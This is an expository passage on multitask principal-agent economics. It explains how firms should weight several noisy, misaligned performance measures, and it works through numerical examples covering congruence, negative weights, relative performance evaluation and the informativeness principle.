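Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, sets out simple cases of misalignment. A measure may respond to only one of two equally valuable tasks, as the audited count does, or it may respond equally to a valuable task and a worthless one, as in Holmström's manipulation example. The squared cosine is ½ in both cases, so leaving out a valuable task does as much harm as rewarding an equally large worthless one. When the measure responds only to work the principal does not value, the squared cosine is zero and no weight on it creates any surplus.

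The same counting works for larger jobs. If a job has ten equally valuable tasks and the measure responds equally to seven of them, the squared cosine is 0.7. If the measure responds equally to all ten tasks and to three worthless activities, the squared cosine is 10/13, or 0.77.

A measure is worth even less when it rewards harmful activity. Gibbons recalls that Sears, the American retailer, once paid its car mechanics according to the profits from repairs that customers authorized. Some mechanics misled customers into authorizing unnecessary repairs, and California officials prepared to close the repair business across the state. Sears abolished the commission in 1992. As a rough illustration, suppose the measure responds equally to necessary and unnecessary repairs, and an unnecessary repair costs the firm half as much as a necessary one earns it. The value vector is then (1, −½), and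 the squared cosine is only 0.1. If the harm is as large as the benefit, m·b is zero, and the best weight is zero however precisely the firm measures profits.

### Why correlation can mislead

A measure that has closely tracked the outcome in the past can still be a poor basis for pay. Gibbons credits Baker's 2000 article with making this clear. In his example, a division's accounting earnings and the firm's share price may be highly correlated because the business cycle moves both. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, while the share price also reflects long-run ones, so paying managers on earnings would lead them to neglect the long run.

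For example, suppose the firm's long-run profit equals selling plus after-care plus market luck with a variance of 1, but arrives too late to use for pay. Monthly earnings equal selling plus the same luck. A customer survey equals selling plus after-care plus unrelated noise, also with a variance of 1. If effort stays the same from month to month, earnings have a correlation of 1 with profit and the survey has a correlation of 0. But when r = 1, the best scheme based on earnings yields a surplus of 0.25, while the best scheme based on the survey yields 0.67.

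Luck in the firm's profit does not affect either figure, because the firm does not mind risk and the salesperson's pay does not depend on that profit. Only noise in the measure he is paid on is costly, and its cost is the same whether or not that noise also affects the firm's profit.

Differences in effort can also mislead. Among salespeople on a flat salary, the conscientious ones may do more selling and more after-care. Sales would then predict each person's value very well, even though after-care does not affect the sales figure. Once the firm pays on sales, people have a reason to increase selling alone, and sales become a weaker predictor of value.

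With a risk-averse agent, a noise factor of ½ lowers the measure's value exactly as much as a squared cosine of ½. Gibbons's lesson that "alignment is more important than noise" is therefore too strong as a general rule. He draws it after assuming that the agent is risk-neutral, so that noise in pay does no harm. His argument against using correlation holds whether the agent is risk-neutral or risk-averse.

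### A low weight does not mean a poor measure

Without noise, the best weight equals the length of b divided by the length of m, times cos θ. Gibbons calls the ratio of lengths "scaling" and cos θ "alignment". Scaling depends partly on the measure's units, which have nothing to do with its quality. If the firm doubles every customer rating, the sensitivities rise to (1, 2) and the noise variance rises to 5. The best weight falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and the surplus stays at 0.45. Schnedler likewise notes that a measure with twice the sensitivity and twice the noise standard deviation (four times the variance) can exactly reproduce the effects of the original once the firm adjusts the pay rate.

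It is different if sensitivity rises and the noise does not. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, show that the weight then first rises and later falls, peaking where m·m = rσ². At low sensitivity, greater sensitivity makes the measure worth relying on. At high sensitivity, the firm needs less weight to get the effort it wants. Customer spending happens to sit exactly at the peak:

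| Sensitivities (noise variance 2, r = 1) | Best weight | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| (½, ½) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (2, 2) | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| (4, 4) | 0.24 | 0.94 |

Ranking these measures by weight alone would put the best one last, and you cannot tell a surplus of 0.2 from one of 0.8 by looking at the weights. Even the size of a bonus in money is a poor guide to how well the measure works.

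A very precise measure can also get a low weight because it is misaligned. Kaarbøe and Olsen report that Baker uses this to explain why firms sometimes put little weight on measures with high signal-to-noise ratios. He explains the choice between paying for inputs and paying for outputs in a similar way. A count of hours worked, for example, may be precise but insensitive to what people do with their time, while profit is closer to what the owner wants but much noisier. Another of his examples is a school system that uses standardized tests but does not pay teachers based on the scores, because they would then teach to the test.

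Kaarbøe and Olsen add that good scores may lead to a later raise by persuading a headteacher that a teacher is talented, or may decide which class the teacher gets next year. Teachers then have a reason to teach to the test even when the scores earn them no bonus. Their effort depends on the combined weight of the bonus and these career rewards, and the school directly sets only the bonus.

### When tasks differ in cost or interact

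So far, a unit of effort has cost the same on every task, and work on one task has not affected the cost of another. Schnedler argues that the usual comparison of congruence and noise depends on both assumptions. He proves that a perfectly congruent measure beats any misaligned one with the same signal-to-noise ratio, for every value vector, only if all tasks are equally costly and do not interact. If either condition fails, a misaligned measure can do at least as well for some value vectors, so the two indices cannot represent the trade-off between directing effort well and protecting the agent from risk.

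To see why, let effort cost a′Ka, where K is a symmetric matrix and every nonzero effort has a positive cost. (The cost used until now is the case K = ½I, where I is the identity matrix.) The agent maximizes w(m·a) − a′Ka, so he sets 2Ka = wm and chooses a = ½wK⁻¹m. The surplus is

½w(b′K⁻¹m) − ¼w²(m′K⁻¹m + 2rσ²)

which gives a best weight of

w = b′K⁻¹m/(m′K⁻¹m + 2rσ²)

and a surplus of ¼(b′K⁻¹m)²/(m′K⁻¹m + 2rσ²). In the first best, effort is ½K⁻¹b and the surplus is ¼b′K⁻¹b. Dividing as before gives the general factors:

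- congruence = (b′K⁻¹m)²/((m′K⁻¹m)(b′K⁻¹b))
- noise factor = 1/(1 + 2rσ²/m′K⁻¹m)

Suppose a unit of selling is worth 2 and a unit of after-care is worth 1, but selling is harder, so that effort costs 2a₁² + ½a₂². Take r = 1 and consider only measures whose noise variance equals m·m. A congruent measure with sensitivities (2, 1) has a noise variance of 5 and yields a surplus of 0.29. Schnedler's formula for the best measure in this class gives sensitivities in the ratio 4 to 5, so the best measure is more sensitive to after-care even though selling is worth twice as much. With sensitivities (4, 5) and a noise variance of 41, the surplus is 0.35.

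The (4, 5) measure is better because the salesperson responds more readily to rewards for easy work. It therefore induces more effort per unit of risk, which outweighs the poorer division of his effort across tasks. The ordinary signal-to-noise ratio doesn't reflect this because it gives equal weight to sensitivity to hard and easy tasks. Schnedler replaces m·m/σ² with m′K⁻¹m/σ², which discounts sensitivity to hard tasks. This adjusted ratio is 0.8 for the congruent measure and 1.4 for the (4, 5) measure. He proves that among measures with the same adjusted ratio, a congruent one is always best.

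A change of units can equalize the costs, but it also alters each measure's signal-to-noise ratio, so measures that looked equally noisy before no longer do. Assuming equal costs is therefore not the harmless simplification that some economists had taken it to be.

### Budde's example

A change of units is not enough when tasks interact. In Budde's example, each of two tasks makes the other easier, but the principal values only one. The tasks could be selling, which the firm values, and keeping client notes, for which it has no direct use. The cost of effort is a₁² − a₁a₂ + a₂², so K has ones on its diagonal and −½ elsewhere. The firm can base pay on a measure of selling alone, with a noise variance of 1, or on a measure that responds equally to both tasks, with a noise variance of 2.

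| | Selling alone | Combined figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivities | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Effort per unit of weight | (⅔, ⅓) | (1, 1) |
| Congruence | 1 | ¾ |
| Noise factor | 1/(1 + 1.5r) | 1/(1 + r) |
| Surplus at r = 0 | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| Surplus at r = 2 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Surplus at r = 4 | 0.048 | 0.050 |

The combined figure does better than selling alone once r exceeds 2, even though both measures have an ordinary signal-to-noise ratio of 1 and selling alone is perfectly congruent. Working on notes makes selling easier, and vice versa, so when both are rewarded the agent responds strongly to a small weight and bears less risk. The adjusted ratio m′K⁻¹m/σ² is 2 for the combined figure and 4/3 for selling alone.

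The reversal is modest. The combined figure never yields a surplus more than 12.5 percent above that from selling alone, however risk-averse the agent is, and both surpluses are small when r is high. The example is more informative about congruence. The old formula would give the combined figure a squared cosine of ½, well below its true congruence of ¾. Notes have some value here because they lower the cost of selling, so the salesperson does ⅓ of a unit of them even in the first best.

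Budde describes the ¾ as the squared cosine of the angle between the effort the firm wants, (⅔, ⅓), and the effort it gets, which is proportional to (1, 1). On ordinary graph paper, the squared cosine of that angle is 0.9. The figure of ¾ is correct only if cost determines lengths and angles, so that the squared length of an effort vector a is a′Ka. That is the right geometry for the problem, because the surplus lost when effort departs from the ideal by d is d′Kd, as the earlier loss was half the ordinary squared distance. (Budde's printed formulas for the two factors have K in places where they need K⁻¹, but his ¾ agrees with the formula above.)

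He also shows how to return to ordinary geometry by redefining the tasks. One new task is (√3/2)(a₁ − a₂) and the other is ½(a₁ + a₂). The cost is then the sum of their squares, the value vector is (1/√3, 1), and the combined figure has sensitivities (0, 2), so the ordinary squared cosine is ¾. But nobody can assign the first of these tasks to a salesperson, since it consists of selling minus note-keeping.

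If selling and notes compete for his time instead, the off-diagonal entries of K become +½, so notes make selling harder, while the sensitivities and the value vector stay the same. If effort cannot be negative, paying on the combined figure can achieve at most a third of the first best, even without noise. This competition can even justify weakening the reward for a task the firm measures well.

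To rank measures, a principal therefore has to know what each task costs the agent, as well as what it is worth to her and how sensitive and noisy each measure is. Schnedler points out that probably only the agent knows these costs, and that a manager has an incentive to misrepresent them. Letting the manager design the scheme creates the opposite problem, since he often does not know what each task is worth to his employer.

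## How should several measures be weighted?

A firm can pay on several measures at once, but it has to calculate the best weights together because each one depends on the others. If two measures reward the same work, a high weight on one is a reason for a lower weight on the other.

Under weights w the agent chooses effort a = M′w, so the surplus is

b·M′w − ½w′MM′w − (r/2)w′Σw

Setting the derivative with respect to every weight to zero gives (MM′ + rΣ)w = Mb, and therefore

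w = (MM′ + rΣ)⁻¹Mb

surplus = ½b′M′(MM′ + rΣ)⁻¹Mb

This is the solution to Feltham and Xie's model. The vector Mb shows how strongly each measure responds to the effort the firm wants. The off-diagonal entries of MM′ show how far the measures overlap, meaning how much one of them responds to the effort that another rewards. The matrix rΣ is the price of risk. In the sales job with r = 1, the equations are

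1.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 1

0.5w₁ + 2.5w₂ = 1.5

and they give the weights of ½ and ½ and the surplus of 0.625 that the introduction stated without proof. If effort costs a′Ka instead, the same steps give w = (MK⁻¹M′ + 2rΣ)⁻¹MK⁻¹b.

### Holmström and Milgrom's version

Holmström and Milgrom allow any convex cost of effort C(a), but in their solution every task has its own measure. A weight is then simply the price of a unit of that task, and the agent works on the task until his marginal cost equals the price. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of C, and let g list the marginal value of each task to the principal. A small change dw in the weights changes effort by H⁻¹dw. Each extra unit of effort adds g − w to the surplus, because w is also the agent's marginal cost. Setting this gain equal to the extra cost of risk gives H⁻¹(g − w) = rΣw, or

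w = (I + rHΣ)⁻¹g

With the usual cost, H is the identity matrix and this is the general formula with M = I.

If the tasks do not interact and the noises are independent, each weight is gᵢ/(1 + rHᵢᵢσᵢ²). This is the one-task solution, so the principal can set each commission separately. If the tasks interact in the agent's cost, the principal must set the commissions jointly. Interactions in value, such as two tasks that are worth more together than apart, affect the weights only through the marginal values g.

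Assuming one measure per task doesn't rule out the sales job, where the customer rating reflects two tasks. Holmström and Milgrom point out that you can redefine the agent's choices so that each measure reflects exactly one of them. Here the new tasks are "whatever raises the sales figure", e₁ = a₁, and "whatever raises the rating", e₂ = ½a₁ + a₂. Their combined value is ½e₁ + e₂ and their cost is ½e₁² + ½(e₂ − ½e₁)². Doing more of one new task lowers the marginal cost of the other, so the overlap between the measures has become an interaction between the tasks. The formula again gives weights of ½ and ½.

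If the cost function is more complicated, H changes with effort, so the formula no longer gives the weights directly. *Scalable Principal-Agent Contract Design via Gradient-Based Optimization* (Galanti, Bookseller and Ray, 2025) proposes a numerical method for such cases, including those with several tasks and nonlinear pay. The method finds the agent's best response to a trial contract, uses his first-order condition to work out how that response would change with the contract, and adjusts the contract to benefit the principal. It recovers the known answers in benchmark problems with normal noise and exponential utility, which is a good check on the arithmetic. In harder problems, though, a method of this kind can settle on a contract that is better than similar contracts but not the best overall.

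### A regression with a price on risk

The surplus can also be written as what the firm loses relative to the first best:

surplus = ½b·b − ½|b − M′w|² − (r/2)w′Σw

The best weights minimize the squared gap between the effort the firm wants, b, and the effort it gets, M′w, plus a penalty for risk. This is a regression with one observation per task. The value of the task is the number to be explained, the sensitivities of the measures to that task are the explanatory variables, and the weights are the coefficients. Statisticians call a regression with a penalty on large coefficients a ridge regression. They usually choose the size of the penalty by trial, to avoid fitting noise in the data. Here the penalty is an actual cost, r times the variance of pay, which determines its size.

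If the agent is risk neutral, the penalty is zero and the optimal weights solve an ordinary least squares problem. The agent's effort is then the projection of b onto the set of efforts that the measures can reward. Budde (2007), in *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard*, shows that the surplus, as a share of the first best, is the squared cosine of the angle between b and this projected effort. The congruence of a single measure is a special case. If the firm has as many measures as tasks and none is redundant, the fit is perfect and the agent chooses the first-best effort.

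Budde uses this result to answer a concern that Robert Kaplan and David Norton raised about their balanced scorecard, which tracks financial and nonfinancial results together. They feared that paying managers on a weighted sum of the scores would reward those who did well on a few objectives and neglected the rest. Budde calls a scorecard balanced if no change in effort can move one score without also moving another score or the firm's value. With a balanced scorecard and no duplicate scores, some weighted sum induces first-best effort from a risk-neutral manager, so lopsided scores can then come only from luck. The argument holds only if every score is enforceable in a contract, and Budde doubts that customer surveys and similar measures always are.

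When risk is very costly, rΣ swamps MM′ and the weights approach (1/r)Σ⁻¹Mb. If the noises are independent, each measure then gets mᵢ·b/(rσᵢ²), whatever the other measures reward. Overlap matters because two measures that reward the same work can push it to the point where another unit costs nearly as much as it is worth. An agent with tiny weights is nowhere near that point. In the sales job the change looks like this:

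| Risk aversion r | Weight on sales | Weight on rating | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.019 | 0.012 | 0.019 |

The rating should get twice as much weight as sales if the salesperson is risk-neutral, and about three fifths as much if the salesperson is very risk-averse. As risk aversion increases from zero, the weight on sales at first rises slightly. This is because the firm puts less weight on the noisy rating, which also rewarded selling, and makes up part of the lost incentive by putting more weight on the more precise sales figure.

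*Strategy Communication and Measurement Systems* (Courty, 1997) also derives weights from a regression. In its model, the head office understands the firm's strategy and a local manager understands the projects, but neither can fully explain what they know to the other. The head office asks the manager to maximize a weighted sum of measures. The best weights are approximately the coefficients from regressing, across projects, the value added by another unit of investment on the resulting gains in the measures. As a test, Courty suggests estimating these weights from a representative sample of projects and comparing them with the ones the firm uses.

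He also adds risk aversion to the model, which brings back the penalty rΣ, but he argues that the penalty often hardly matters. That would help firms, since few of them know Σ. In his example, a manager earns $40,000 and controls a budget of $500,000, so his own effort is 8 percent of what goes into the projects. Because he bears so little of the cost, small weights are enough to steer him, and the risk premium is proportional to the square of the weights. If the salesperson bore 8 percent of the cost of his effort and the firm bore the rest, the best weights at r = 1 would be about 0.04 and 0.08, almost exactly in the risk-free ratio. This assumes that the manager has no other stake in where the money goes. If he prefers some projects for his own reasons, such small weights will not change his choices.

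Regressing past results on past measures usually gives the wrong weights, for the same reasons that correlation can mislead. It would give the right weights if the firm had a record of the value b·a and effort on each task had varied at random from month to month, independently and with variance 1/r, which real effort does not do. In that case, the measures would have a covariance matrix of MM′/r + Σ and a covariance of Mb/r with value, so the regression coefficients would be (MM′ + rΣ)⁻¹Mb.

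### Measures that overlap

Suppose a support technician solves customers' problems and writes up the solutions, and the firm values both tasks equally, so b = (1, 1). A count of closed tickets has sensitivities (2, 1), since good notes help to close later tickets. An audit of the notes has sensitivities (0, 1). For both measures rσ² = 1, and the noises are independent. The equations are

6w₁ + w₂ = 3

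w₁ + 2w₂ = 1

and the best weights are 5/11 on tickets and 3/11 on the audit.

| Paid on | Weight on tickets | Weight on audit | Solving | Writing up | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets only | 0.50 | – | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Audit only | – | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.818 |

Each measure gets a lower weight than it would if the firm used it alone. The audit's weight falls by almost half because the ticket count already rewards some of the writing. The surplus from using both measures is also not the sum of the surpluses from using each alone. It would be if the two measures rewarded entirely separate work, because MM′ would then have zeros off its diagonal and the firm could set each weight independently.

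The technician still does less writing than solving. Weights of ½ and ½ would produce one unit of each but expose him to more risk, leaving a surplus of 0.75, no better than with tickets alone. For a very risk-averse technician, tickets should get three times as much weight as the audit, because they respond three times as strongly to the effort the firm wants.

### Negative weights

Holmström's manipulation example applies to a bank that counts new accounts. Opening accounts that customers want and opening accounts they never asked for both raise the count, so its sensitivities are (1, 1), while b = (1, 0). Suppose the bank also counts accounts that stay unused, a measure with sensitivities (0, 1). Again, rσ² = 1 for each measure and the noises are independent.

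The count of unused accounts has no value as the only measure, because it reflects nothing the bank values. Rewarding it would encourage manipulation, and penalizing it would only expose the employee to risk. If the bank uses only new accounts, the best weight is 1/3 and the surplus is 0.167. With both measures, the best weights are 2/5 on new accounts and −1/5 on unused ones, and the surplus rises to 0.2. The employee's useful work rises from 0.33 to 0.4, and his manipulation falls from 0.33 to 0.2. His risk cost rises from 0.056 to 0.1, but the gain from the better division of effort is larger than this increase.

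The deduction works like a suppressor variable in regression, which does not predict the outcome by itself but improves the prediction by removing an irrelevant part of another variable. Here the deduction removes part of the reward for manipulation. Weights of 1 and −1 would remove all of that reward, and they are best when the employee is risk-neutral. As risk becomes more costly, the deduction shrinks faster than the reward, and in the limit the bank ignores unused accounts.

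A firm may put a negative weight on a measure of work that it wants done. Suppose the second task in this example is worth 0.2 instead of nothing. A firm that had only the second measure would give it a weight of 0.1. If the firm also has the first measure, the weight on the second is −0.12. The first measure rewards both tasks equally, even though the first task is worth five times as much, and the negative weight corrects some of the overpayment for the second. The employee still does 0.32 units of the second task, which is more than the first best. In this example, the weight on the second measure is positive only when a unit of the second task is worth more than half as much as a unit of the first.

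Deductions are also easier to evade than rewards. An employee who loses pay for each unused account could put a few dollars through each one. Holmström and Milgrom observe that if an agent can always lower a measure at no cost to himself, a weight that ought to be negative has to be zero. They are considering tasks that compete for the agent's time, where even a perfectly precise measure can call for a negative weight. In the bank example, a zero weight would return the surplus to 0.167. Courty rules out negative weights because his measures rise with investment at a diminishing rate, and a penalty on such a measure can leave the manager without a well-behaved best choice. The linear model avoids this problem because its measures have constant sensitivities and the agent's costs always rise at an increasing rate.

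### Measures of luck

A measure that the agent cannot influence has only zeros in its row of M, but the formula can still give it a nonzero weight if its noise is correlated with the noise in another measure.

Take a salesperson whose only task is selling and whose sales also depend on the market. Call the noise variance of his sales σ₁², the variance of a market index σ₂², and the correlation between them ρ. The equation for the index says that its covariance with his total pay must be zero, which gives

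w₂ = −ρ(σ₁/σ₂)w₁

The ratio ρσ₁/σ₂ is the slope from regressing the noise in sales on the index, so the firm subtracts its best guess of the luck and pays on what is left. The weight on sales becomes m·b/(m·m + rσ₁²(1 − ρ²)). For the purpose of incentives, the index cuts the noise variance of sales by a fraction ρ². With r = 1, both variances equal to 1, and a unit of effort worth 1, the numbers are:

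| Correlation with the index | Weight on sales | Weight on index | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | −0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | −0.59 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.50 |

The firm gains because the salesperson bears less risk for any given weight on sales, and because this lower risk leads the firm to raise that weight. Most of the benefit requires a high correlation, since an index with a correlation of 0.5 removes only a quarter of the variance. If the correlation is negative, the index gets a positive weight and reduces risk in the same way.

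A colleague's sales can replace the index, in a scheme called relative performance evaluation. Suppose two salespeople share market luck with a variance of 0.8, and each has independent luck with a variance of 0.2. The noise in their sales then has a correlation of 0.8, so each should be paid on his own sales minus 0.8 times the other's. The colleague's normal effort doesn't distort the comparison, because the firm can predict it and adjust the fixed payment. Comparing each person with the average of nine colleagues works even better, because the colleagues' independent luck mostly averages out. The firm then subtracts 0.97 times the average, and the surplus rises from 0.37 to 0.41.

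The firm uses the colleague's sales figure only as information about the market, not to punish him for doing well or to encourage competition. But the scheme does give each salesperson a reason to damage the other's results if he can, and no reason to help. Suppose he can help, and that a unit of help takes him as much effort as a unit of selling, raises his colleague's sales by one and is worth as much to the firm. With the same correlation of 0.8, the best weights are then 0.36 on his own sales and 0.36 on his colleague's. If help is worth only 0.4 as much as selling, the firm's reason to reward help cancels its reason to filter out shared luck, and the colleague's sales get no weight. So a firm cannot decide from shared luck alone whether to pay people for beating their colleagues or for helping them. Kambhampati's joint bonuses had another purpose, to guard against unknown shortcuts.

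### Sensitivity times precision

For jobs with one task there is a much simpler rule. Rajiv Banker and Srikant Datar showed in 1989, for a broad class of noise distributions, that the relative weight on a measure should be its sensitivity times its precision, where precision is one over the noise variance. (If the noises are correlated, the sensitivities need an adjustment.) The rule drops out of the general formula. With one task, M is a single column m, the task's value b is a number, and the weights reduce to

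w = Σ⁻¹m · b/(r + m′Σ⁻¹m)

Everything after Σ⁻¹m is a common multiplier, so Σ⁻¹m determines the relative weights. If the noises are independent, each measure's relative weight is mᵢ/σᵢ². If two measures both have a sensitivity of 1 and their noise variances are 0.5 and 2, the more precise one gets four times the weight. *Aggregation and Measurement Errors in Performance Evaluation* (2004) points out that the best proxy for unseen effort in this kind of model is the generalized least squares estimator, the standard way to combine measurements with unequal or correlated errors. In a one-task job, the best pay scheme therefore uses the same relative weights as the best estimate of effort.

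Neither r nor b affects the ratio of the weights, so a firm could judge everyone who does the job by the same composite score, however cautious they are, and vary only the rate it pays per point.

The rule can fail when the agent has several tasks. Datar, Kulp and Lambert (2001), in *Balancing Performance Measures*, describe the best contract as a trade-off between the congruence of the overall measure and the risk it imposes on the agent. They find that making a measure more sensitive to the agent's effort need not raise its weight, even if the measure is perfectly congruent with the firm's outcome.

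The technician's job shows how this can happen. Suppose the ticket count had at first responded equally to both tasks, with sensitivities (1, 1), so that it was perfectly congruent. The best weights would have been 0.6 on tickets and 0.2 on the audit, a ratio of 3 to 1. Then the count becomes twice as sensitive to problem-solving, with the same noise, which gives the sensitivities (2, 1) used above. Its weight falls to 0.45 while the audit's rises to 0.27, and the ratio drops to 5 to 3. Tickets have become a stronger signal, and the surplus has risen from 0.7 to 0.818. But rewarding tickets now encourages the technician to favour problem-solving, so the firm puts more weight on the audit to offset this.

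The change in direction causes this. If the ticket count had become twice as sensitive to both tasks, it would have stayed congruent, and the ratio of the weights would have doubled to 6 to 1. The ticket count's absolute weight would still have fallen, to 0.43, but Kaarbøe and Olsen's result for a single measure implies that this can happen with one task too, so the relative weight is the better guide to what a second task changes.

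*Aggregating Performance Measures in Multi-Task Agencies* (Thiele, 2009) shows that a firm should combine measures to make effort undistorted only if the same combination also makes the agent's overall evaluation as precise as possible. When tasks are equally costly, the first-order condition is M(b − a) = rΣw. If effort is undistorted, a is a multiple of b, so w must be proportional to Σ⁻¹Mb, the combination with the most value per unit of risk. In the sales job, this would hold if the rating's noise variance were three quarters of that of sales. It is actually two and a half times as large, so the firm does best to accept a tilt towards selling.

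No single composite score suits everyone, because the right combination of sales and ratings depends on how risk-averse the salesperson is and on what the firm values. *Sufficient Aggregation of Performance Measures* (Yoo, 2011) proves a general version of this. Condensing the measures into fewer scores than there are tasks loses information, and the scores then have to be tailored to each manager and firm. With at least as many scores as tasks, the same scores can be used for everybody.

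In the linear model, such scores are easy to construct. An equivalent way to write the weights is

w = Σ⁻¹M(M′Σ⁻¹M + rI)⁻¹b

so pay depends on the measures only through one score per task, and each score follows Banker and Datar's rule for that task. With independent noises, it adds up the measures after multiplying each by its sensitivity to the task and its precision. In the sales job, the selling score is 2 times the sales figure plus 0.4 times the rating, and the after-care score is 0.8 times the rating. The firm should pay 0.25 per point of the selling score and 0.5 per point of the after-care score, which reproduces the weights of ½ and ½. Another firm with the same measures but twice the value on after-care could use the same scores and pay 0.18 and 1.07 per point. Even with forty measures, a job with two tasks would need only two scores.

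## When is it worth adding another measure?

In the model, a free measure never does harm, because the firm can give it a weight of zero. How much it helps depends on the measures the firm already uses. Holmström proved in *Moral hazard and observability* (1979) that, for a job with one task, an extra measure has value if and only if it is informative about the agent's effort. Economists call this the informativeness principle.

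### The informativeness principle

Let x be what the firm already observes, let y be the new measure, and let f(x, y; a) be the probability of seeing both when effort is a. The new measure is uninformative if

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a)

for some functions g and h. Once the firm knows x, the chance of each value of y then no longer depends on effort. A manager's rough recollection of the month's sales is uninformative if the firm has the sales figure itself, because the recollection is just that figure plus some errors of memory. A supervisor's occasional glance into the office is informative if she is even slightly more likely to find a hard-working salesperson at his desk.

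The proof has two halves. If y is uninformative, the firm can replace any scheme that uses it with one that pays a fixed amount for each value of x, chosen to leave the agent equally well off. His incentives stay the same and he bears no more risk, so the firm pays no more. If y is informative, the firm can start from the best scheme based on x and pay slightly more after values of y that point to hard work, and slightly less after the others. The extra incentive grows in proportion to this adjustment, while the extra risk grows with its square, so a small enough adjustment is always worthwhile, however noisy y is.

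Holmström's example is a repairman whose care determines how long a machine is likely to run. The machine can also stop because a component he does not look after fails. If the firm can tell which component failed, it should pay him more when the other component failed than when his did. When both are equally likely to fail first, Holmström's formulas imply that, for the same level of care, knowing which one failed halves the extra pay the firm must offer the repairman to compensate him for risk.

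A firm cannot use the principle to work out how much a measure is worth. If y is expensive to collect, Holmström suggests collecting it only after bad results, or at random, since it is still informative when collected in these ways. He also warns that an informative measure may be worthless to a firm that uses only simple contracts, such as linear ones. For example, if harder work makes a measure less variable without changing its average, a linear scheme usually cannot use it.

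### A test for several tasks

With several tasks, a measure can also be valuable because it redirects effort. Suppose the firm already has the best weights w on its existing measures, and they induce effort a\*. It now puts a small weight ε on a new measure j with sensitivities m_j, which changes effort by εm_j. One more unit of each task is worth b to the firm and costs the agent a\*, so value minus effort cost rises by ε times m_j·(b − a\*). The variance of pay rises by about 2ε times the covariance between the new measure's noise and current pay, and the charge for risk is r/2 times that. The new measure therefore has value exactly when

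m_j·(b − a\*) ≠ r × Cov(noise of j, current pay)

The measure should get a positive weight if the left side is larger and a negative weight if it is smaller. If the two sides are equal, no weight on it can raise the surplus, because the surplus is concave in the weights and so reaches its maximum wherever its slope is zero.

The gap between the effort the firm wants and the effort it gets is b − a\*. In the sales job, with r = 1 and weights of ½ on the sales figure and the customer rating, effort is (0.75, 0.5) and the gap is (0.25, 0.5). The table applies the test to four possible third measures, each with a noise variance of 1. Their noise is independent of the existing measures, except that the market index has a covariance of 0.4 with the noise in sales.

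| Possible third measure | Sensitivities | Left side | Right side | Best weight | Gain in surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer problems resolved | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.080 |
| Independent estimate of sales | (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.024 |
| Time spent with new customers | (2, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Market index | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.2 | −0.23 | 0.023 |

The count of resolved problems and the second estimate of sales are equally noisy, but the count adds over three times as much because after-care is further below what the firm wants. The index does not reflect effort and is useful only for filtering out luck.

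Time spent with new customers is informative about both tasks, but rewarding or penalizing it here would add nothing to the surplus, even without noise. Rewarding it would increase selling by two units for every unit of after-care lost, and after-care is twice as valuable at the margin, so the effects cancel. Penalizing it would do the reverse. The gain is exactly zero only because of these particular numbers, but it is also small in nearby cases. At r = 2, the measure would add only 0.003 to the surplus.

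The size of the gain also has a formula. Let g be the left side of the test minus the right side, and let k = Mm_j + rc_j, where c_j lists the covariances of the new noise with the existing ones. With

D = m_j·m_j + rσ_j² − k′(MM′ + rΣ)⁻¹k

the best weight on the new measure is g/D and the gain is g²/2D, once the firm has adjusted its other weights. This gain is the most that the firm should pay for the measure.

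Holmström's principle is a special case of the test. At the best weights, M(b − a\*) = rΣw, and substituting this into the covariance term turns the test into

(m_j − M′Σ⁻¹c_j)·(b − a\*) ≠ 0

The bracket is the new measure's sensitivity after subtracting what the existing measures already capture, and it is zero when the new measure is uninformative. In a job with one task, the gap is positive whenever risk is costly, so every informative measure is worth adding. With several tasks, the bracket and the gap are vectors and can be at right angles, in which case even an informative measure is not worth adding.

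Evidence about effort can also cancel out in the more general contract that Yoo analyses, so linear pay is not the only reason for this exception. In that contract, pay depends on the evidence about each task multiplied by a number that reflects how much the principal wants to increase that task. In the linear model, these numbers are the gap divided by r, which is why the firm in the earlier example paid 0.25 per point of the selling score and 0.5 per point of the after-care score.

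### When can misalignment be removed entirely?

If we ignore risk, the firm can get exactly the effort it wants when some weights w satisfy M′w = b, which means that b is a weighted sum of the rows of M. One measure can be enough, as three-year customer spending was in the sales job.

Even a large number of measures can fail if they share the same fault. Suppose a school values teaching in reading and arithmetic equally and doesn't value drilling pupils in test technique, so b = (1, 1, 0). Its reading test has sensitivities (1, 0, 1) and its arithmetic test has sensitivities (0, 1, 1), since drill raises both scores. Whatever the weights, the reward for drill equals the sum of the rewards for the two subjects. With a risk-neutral teacher, the school does best by putting a weight of ⅓ on each test. The teacher then does ⅓ of a unit of teaching in each subject and ⅔ of a unit of drill, which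 yields a third of the first-best surplus. Adding more tests with the same fault would not raise that share.

Adding one test with a different fault would correct the misalignment. Suppose a new reading test has sensitivities (1, 0, ½), so drill helps only half as much as on the old one. Weights of −3 on the old reading test, 4 on the new one and 1 on arithmetic then reward each subject fully and drill not at all. Feltham and Xie call work such as drill "window dressing", and in their 1994 model a firm can combine measures to reduce misalignment as well as risk.

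If a scorecard is balanced in Budde's sense, no score can move alone without a change in the firm's value. Each row of M is then a weighted sum of b and the other rows. If the scorecard is also minimal, meaning that no score's sensitivities are a weighted sum of the others', b must have a nonzero coefficient in each of these sums. Solving for b gives the first-best weights, none of which is zero.

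Budde states that balance alone makes the first best attainable, but the proof also requires minimality. Two copies of the same sales count pass his test for balance because neither can change without the other, but no weighted sum of them rewards after-care.

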